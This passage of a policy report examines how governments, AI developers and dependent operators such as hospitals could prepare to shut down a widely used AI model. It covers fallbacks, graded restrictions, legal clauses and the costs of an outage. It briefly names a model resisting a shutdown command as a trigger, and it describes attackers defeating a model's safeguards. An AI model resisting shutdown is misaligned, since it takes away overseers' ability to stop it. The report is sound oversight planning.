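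These safeguards would protect a company from a government that was too eager to act, but wouldn't stop a government from sparing a company it favoured. A president could be as lenient with the developer of a dangerous model as Trump said he would be with Nvidia. The AI Kill Switch Act lets a company challenge an order but gives nobody else a way to challenge the secretary's decision not to issue one.

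## What would have to be in place for a shutdown to be possible?

A government could take a widely used AI system offline without causing serious harm only if the system's users could manage without it, its developer could stop it in stages, and the law made clear who decides. This shutdown readiness consists of the authority, technical means, fallbacks and practice to stop a system in the time available. Most of these elements already exist, mainly in financial regulation, but no country appears to have combined them for AI.

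| What is needed | Who must act | Main cost | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of functions that rely on AI | Each operator | Staff time | EU financial firms must list their digital suppliers |
| A tested fallback and a limit on downtime | Each operator | A second supplier and practised staff | EU financial firms must have tested exit plans, though some lag behind |
| Graded controls and notice to essential users | Developer | Engineering, and finding out who the users are | In part; developers can already block accounts and uses |
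| An older version kept ready | Developer | Servers and upkeep | Informally; older Claude models stayed online in June 2026 |
| A wind-down plan | Developer | Planning, and money set aside | Four cloud companies must have one for British finance |
| A named decision-maker, triggers and review | Legislature | Expert staff, and the risk of misuse | The European Commission can order a recall; the US has only a bill |
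| Compensation rules | Legislature | Public money | No known scheme for AI shutdowns |
| Regular drills | Everyone above | Lost working hours | Large EU banks must test their defences against hackers |

### What users need

An operator that depends on AI should start by listing the functions that use it. For each function, the list should show which model it uses, including any model inside another vendor's product, and how long the function can be down before people come to serious harm. British financial regulators call this limit an impact tolerance. A hospital might decide that it can go one day without sorting referrals but two weeks without automated discharge letters. It can then test whether its staff can find the urgent referrals by hand within a day.

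The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required much of this from banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for digital services, which on an ordinary reading include hosted AI models, and mark the ones that support critical or important functions. For those functions, the firm needs a documented exit plan that it has tested and periodically reviews. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the work and data to another supplier or bring them in-house. A regulation adopted under the act (European Union, 2024) also requires firms to test their continuity plans against "severe but plausible scenarios", and losing a main AI model overnight has clearly been plausible since June 2026.

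The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) suits an orderly exit better than an emergency. It requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves elsewhere. A developer that withdrew a dangerous model overnight could not honour that term. Some developers that sell to European banks may therefore already have a duty to continue service, though only under contract. EU lawmakers could add an exception for safety. Until they do, banks would be wise to test their exit plans against a supplier that offers no transition.

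Early evidence on how well DORA works is mixed. *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* (Tuominen, 2026) reports that some banks are behind on renegotiating supplier contracts and planning for continuity, the two duties that would matter most in a shutdown. The admission is more credible because Tuominen sits on the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board and otherwise praises the act. Changes to IT systems were the root cause of 38% of the major incidents that banks reported in 2025. Switching to another AI model in a hurry is such a change, so an untested fallback could cause a second failure.

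Banks meanwhile grew more dependent on cloud services, which rose from around 4% of their IT budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025, according to Tuominen. DORA began to apply only in 2025, so these figures can't show whether exit plans discourage firms from relying on a few suppliers.

Some of the pressure to plan now comes from politics. ECB Banking Supervision has warned that geopolitical tension could disrupt services from suppliers outside the EU. In July, Bain's *Resilience by Design* (2026) similarly advised companies that export controls and other national policies can cut off access to a model. Bain is a consultancy with an interest in selling such advice, but the US government had just shown that the risk was real.

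Britain has started to regulate banks' technology suppliers as well as the banks themselves. In July 2026 the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first "critical third parties", meaning suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Regulators can demand information from them and enforce rules on the services they provide to the financial sector. According to Finextra, a financial technology news site, these suppliers must also plan for an orderly wind-down or transfer of their services. Banks keep their own duties, including contingency planning, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

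The British regime is less than five months old, so it has almost no record to judge. Its purpose, set out in the Bank of England's *Critical third parties to the UK financial sector* (2024), is to manage risks to the financial system. Regulators with that purpose would probably try to prevent a supplier's sudden withdrawal, so the regime would also need a safety exception.

Neither regime covers hospitals, and neither guarantees that a fallback will work without AI. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) studied AI that monitors and helps run physical infrastructure. They warn that such systems struggle with cascading failures outside the assumptions of their training, and they recommend matching human oversight to the complexity of the task and the severity of a mistake. An emergency shutdown is likely to create such unfamiliar conditions, so it would be risky for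 an operator to have only a second AI model as a fallback, even one from a different company.

Manual fallbacks need people who still know how to do the work. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, proposes that governments fund training and skill retention in essential occupations, much as they maintain a military reserve. Price notes that when 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. That worked because enough of them were still alive and willing to help. If students avoid a profession because they expect AI to take it over, there will eventually be no retired experts to call.

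### What developers need

Developers need options between leaving a model alone and switching it off for everyone. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes an early set of such options, drawing on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents, and sorts them into five groups.

| Correction | Example | Likely effect on a hospital that sorts referrals with the model |
|---|---|---|
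| Restrict users | Block suspicious accounts, or serve only approved customers | None, if the hospital is on the approved list |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Slower sorting on busy days |
| Limit capabilities | Filter dangerous answers, or stop the model from acting on its own | Probably small |
| Limit uses | Ban high-stakes applications | Could end the referral service |
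| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it | Complete loss of the service |

Two invented scenarios in the paper show when a partial measure is enough. In one, people use a model to run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The developer caps use for everyone except pre-approved customers in areas such as energy and emergency services, and contacts other safety-critical customers individually to discuss their fallbacks. In the second, attackers have learned to defeat the model's safeguards and obtain instructions for making airborne rabies. The developer considers keeping approved customers online, but withdraws the model from everyone because it concludes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

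An approved list is therefore useful but can't replace a fallback, because the developer may have to ignore the list in the worst emergencies. The list also takes time to build. In an emergency, a developer would find it as hard to identify hospitals as Anthropic found it to identify foreign nationals in June 2026, especially hospitals that use the model through another company's product.

Contracts should tell customers that the developer may restrict or stop the model for safety. O'Brien and colleagues recommend this, along with a dedicated response team and thresholds for acting. They would let software impose some restrictions when a failure could spread quickly, and leave people to decide cases that need more thought.

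Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before either had many dependent users. O'Brien and colleagues also worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw models that many other products relied on, particularly if a less careful competitor could take the customers. They suggested regulation, industry standards or financial incentives to offset this reluctance.

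Keeping an older version of the model ready could reduce the disruption from a shutdown. The developer would need enough servers to run it and would have to keep testing it against newly discovered attacks. When someone reports a dangerous flaw in the current model, the developer should immediately check the older one for the same flaw. If the older version has it, or if nobody can tell, that version has to go offline as well.

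A wind-down plan would cover a permanent shutdown of the model. It should set out the order in which customers lose access, how they retrieve their data, who answers their questions and how the developer would pay for the wind-down if it were going bankrupt. Officials might still choose another course, as the Swiss authorities did with Credit Suisse.

All of this assumes the developer controls every copy. O'Brien and colleagues excluded models with published weights because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates the readiness of technical tools that governments could use to halt dangerous AI work wherever it takes place. Inspecting data centres and restricting what runs in them got the highest rating, meaning no technological hurdle remains. Securing model weights against theft still needs significant effort, and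 controls built into AI chips lack even working prototypes. These preliminary estimates from 2025 suggest that a government could prepare fairly soon to stop a model in known data centres, but should not count on stopping copies that have spread.

### What governments need

One official should have the power to order a shutdown, and a deputy should be able to use it when that official is unreachable. Both need the contact details of developers and data-centre operators, as well as draft orders that cite the relevant law. These preparations cost very little. In the United States, the main obstacle is that Congress hasn't passed a law for the orders to cite.

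The triggers should combine events with evidence of dangerous abilities. Events, such as a model resisting a shutdown command, are easier to define but may come too late. Such evidence could give earlier warning, but *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* estimates that defining measurable thresholds for dangerous abilities still needs significant work. It would be safer for most triggers to require a decision by a short deadline than to stop the system automatically, because a false alarm could disrupt thousands of services. Automatic suspension makes more sense for a system whose users have all shown that they can manage without it.

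Review should cover refusals to shut a system down as well as shutdown orders. A law could let a few public bodies, such as a health regulator or a national AI testing institute, formally request a shutdown and receive written reasons within two days if the official refuses. The reasons might have to stay secret for a while, but the official would know that someone will eventually read them.

Compensation rules affect how developers and users prepare for a shutdown. If the government repaid a developer's lost revenue after every shutdown, the developer would have less reason to make its models safe. If hospitals received full compensation regardless of preparation, they would have less reason to pay for a fallback. A better rule would compensate essential users only if they had tested a fallback within the past year, and developers only if a court found the shutdown order unlawful. DORA offers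 a partial precedent, since it requires contracts to oblige suppliers to help financial firms during an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance.

Regular drills would show whether any of the plans work. DORA requires the most important banks to hire outside "ethical hackers" to attack their live systems at least once every three years, and Tuominen reports that supervisors have notified more than 80 banking groups of their first tests. A shutdown drill could be simpler. A hospital, for example, could disconnect its main model for four hours on a quiet day, and later for a whole day without warning most of the staff.

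Pendleton and colleagues address their recommendations to every branch of the federal and state governments, as well as to companies and non-governmental bodies. They recommend applying practices that have already reduced the risks of introducing other advanced technologies into critical systems. They also argue that the AI investment boom can cover the cost of making the technology more resilient. That is plausible for developers that expect to raise hundreds of billions of dollars, but less convincing for a hospital or a small water utility, which shares the risks of AI without receiving any of that investment.

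In 2025, the Montana Legislature considered requiring shutdown readiness but dropped the requirement. The bill, as first considered, applied to critical infrastructure facilities that AI controlled in whole or in part. Operators would have had to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to maintain a fallback for running the facility without AI, test it and review it every year.

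The Montana Legislature removed all of these duties before passing the *Right to Compute Act* (2025). An operator now only has to write a reasonable risk management policy, and may do so after it has started using the AI system. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes even this requirement as narrow. The requirement covers AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", a term the act doesn't define, and exempts AI that performs a preparatory task for such a decision. A system that sorts referrals for doctors to examine might therefore be exempt. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, a bill that a House committee has approved, would also require risk management policies.

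The Montana act could make a shutdown harder. It requires state and local restrictions on the private use of computers that infringe property rights or free expression to be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI that controls infrastructure as an example of such an interest, but the final act replaced that example with the duty to write a policy. Montana could still argue that stopping a dangerous model meets the test, because the list of examples is not exhaustive, though a developer could cite the deletion in response. The act does not limit the federal government.

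### Three clauses for a designation

If the president designates AI as critical infrastructure, as ARI proposes, the wording of the designation could prevent much of the legal risk. Its first clause would address the concern that the designation itself might keep a system running. Some of the protection would require an act of Congress, because a president cannot cancel duties under statutes or private contracts.

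> This designation does not require anyone to keep an AI system running, or to ask permission before suspending, withdrawing or decommissioning one. No agency or court may treat the designation as evidence that stopping the system would harm the public.

Some security experts would object that the clause defeats the purpose of designation. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls the continuity of computing a national security priority, because an interruption at a data centre could endanger vital national functions. But the clause would still let the government protect data centres from attacks and power failures, and an agency that needs a guaranteed supply of computing could contract for it.

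The objection is stronger when a developer wants to retire a safe but unprofitable model that hospitals use. Congress could handle that case separately by requiring a year's notice for commercial withdrawals. The clause would not block an order under the Defense Production Act unless Congress amended that law too.

The second clause would settle what happens when safety conflicts with a continuity duty.

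> A developer, an operator or the responsible official may suspend an AI system at once on reasonable evidence that it poses a serious danger. This right overrides any legal or contractual duty to keep the system running. Whoever suspends the system must warn essential users immediately, inform the regulator within 24 hours and justify the suspension to an independent reviewer within 14 days.

A grid operator might object that an abrupt stop could cause a blackout more harmful than the flaw. The clause permits a suspension but does not require one, and lawmakers could specify that "at once" allows a staged stop where a sudden one would be dangerous. The reviewer should also ask whether the person who stopped the system considered the harm of stopping it. American law could not release a developer from contracts governed by European law, so those contracts would need a similar exception.

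The third clause would make the government check periodically whether the status is still justified.

> This designation ends after two years unless the responsible official renews it. Before renewing it, the official must publish a summary of which essential services still depend on the system, how they performed in their latest shutdown drill and what they have done to reduce their dependence.

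Renewal could become routine, as it did with the orders that kept the Campbell coal plant open. Requiring drill results would make it harder to renew the designation with a signature alone, but a determined official could still renew it every two years. A fixed limit on renewals would be worse, because the designation could then lapse while hospitals still needed its protection against attack.

Financial regulators already review similar lists. European authorities update their list every year, and it covered 19 critical suppliers in early 2026. The British Treasury can remove a supplier that no longer meets the criteria. Both lists are too new to show whether important companies ever leave them. DORA lets unlisted suppliers ask to join the European list, which suggests that lawmakers expected some companies to want the status. An AI developer that benefited from designation would have the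 same reason to lobby for renewal.

### Thirty days without the main model

Suppose a hospital group uses a hosted model to sort the 600 referrals it receives each day, 30 of which are urgent. The developer then withdraws the model for 30 days because of a dangerous flaw. A clinician can sort 50 referrals a day by hand, so the group needs 12 clinicians to keep up. The numbers are invented.

The unprepared group has no list of its AI systems. Years ago it stopped asking referring doctors to mark urgent cases because the model identified them well, so staff now have to read the referrals in order of arrival. Managers find 4 clinicians for the first week, 8 for the second, 12 for the third and 16 for the last nine days.

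The prepared group has kept the urgency box on its referral form, and six of its clinicians regularly practise sorting referrals by hand. It also has a contract for a second model, which it tests every quarter on old referrals.

| Time since the shutdown | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Staff see an empty list and report an IT fault | The developer's warning reaches the duty manager, who starts manual sorting |
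| 4 hours | Managers learn what has happened and ask each department what has stopped | The list of AI functions shows that discharge letters and staff planning can wait, but referrals can't |
| 24 hours | 400 unread referrals | 300 unread, but clinicians have seen every case marked urgent |
| 3 days | 1,200 unread | 900 unread; the second model passes its final checks |
| 1 week | 2,800 unread | No backlog; two clinicians check the second model's work |
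| 2 weeks | 4,200 unread | No backlog; the second model also takes over discharge letters |
| 3 weeks | 4,200 unread | No backlog |
| 30 days | 2,400 unread | No backlog |

At the peak, the unprepared group's unread referrals include about 210 for urgent patients. A referral that arrives during the second week waits seven days before anyone reads it. The group could also buy access to a second model during the outage, but if connecting and checking it took four weeks, the original would be almost ready to return.

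The prepared group still suffers some harm. If referring doctors fail to mark 6 of the 30 urgent cases each day, about 10 of the unmarked cases are still unread after three days. The second model then finds them, so none waits much longer than three days.

Manual sorting also takes clinicians away from patients. If each clinician would otherwise see 12 patients a day, the unprepared group cancels 3,744 appointments over the month and the prepared group cancels 864.

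The prepared group does much worse if the second model has the same flaw as the first. It then has to call in six more clinicians from day four and sort everything by hand until day 30. It loses 4,104 appointments, more than the unprepared group did. But clinicians still see marked cases on the day they arrive, and the others wait only about a day and a half. Most of the benefit for urgent patients comes from the box on the form and the practised staff, which cost much less than a second model.

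A grid operator that used AI to balance supply and demand could not follow the same timetable. It would have to run conventional software alongside the AI all the time, and pay for that second system even if it never needed it.

### What readiness would cost

Preparation looks expensive in a year without an emergency. Suppose the hospital group pays $150,000 a year for the second model and its tests, and its six clinicians each practise for half a day every quarter. The practice takes up 144 appointments a year, while preparation saves 2,880 appointments in a 30-day outage if the second model is sound. In appointments alone, practice is worthwhile if such an outage happens more than once every 20 years. Managers would still have to justify the $150,000 every year, and half a day a quarter may be too little to maintain the skill.

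Readiness also makes everyday work less efficient. To keep the option of changing models, a hospital has to avoid features that only one model offers, and may have to accept somewhat worse results. Referring doctors spend a few seconds filling in a box that the model doesn't need. These losses are small, but they recur every day, so a manager looking for savings will notice them long before anyone notices the benefit.

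Many operators might also choose the same fallback. If a hundred hospital groups all planned to move to one rival model, they could overload it. DORA's registers help supervisors see which suppliers financial firms use now. A health regulator that set up similar registers should also ask hospitals which supplier they would turn to next, and keep the answers secure because an attacker could use them.

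A government that can shut systems down cheaply will probably do it more often. In the earlier invented example of a model that might cause $50 billion of harm, a shutdown with a 30-day gap would be justified only if the chance of that harm was above 2.4%. With a three-day gap, the threshold falls to 0.24%. Experts can't reliably distinguish a risk that small from no risk, so some shutdowns would be false alarms. Reviewers should count these false alarms, because users who have been through several needless shutdowns may resist a necessary one.

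An attacker with faked evidence of a flaw, or a president punishing a developer, might also deliberately force an unjustified shutdown. Requiring independent approvals would make this harder, but would also slow a genuine emergency stop. Fallbacks would protect hospitals and their patients whether or not the shutdown was justified, but they would not help the developer, which would lose its customers in either case.

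Operators can have good reasons to prepare even if they doubt that AI is dangerous, because the same fallback would help the hospital through a cyberattack, a supplier's bankruptcy, a sudden price rise or an ordinary outage like the one in September 2026.
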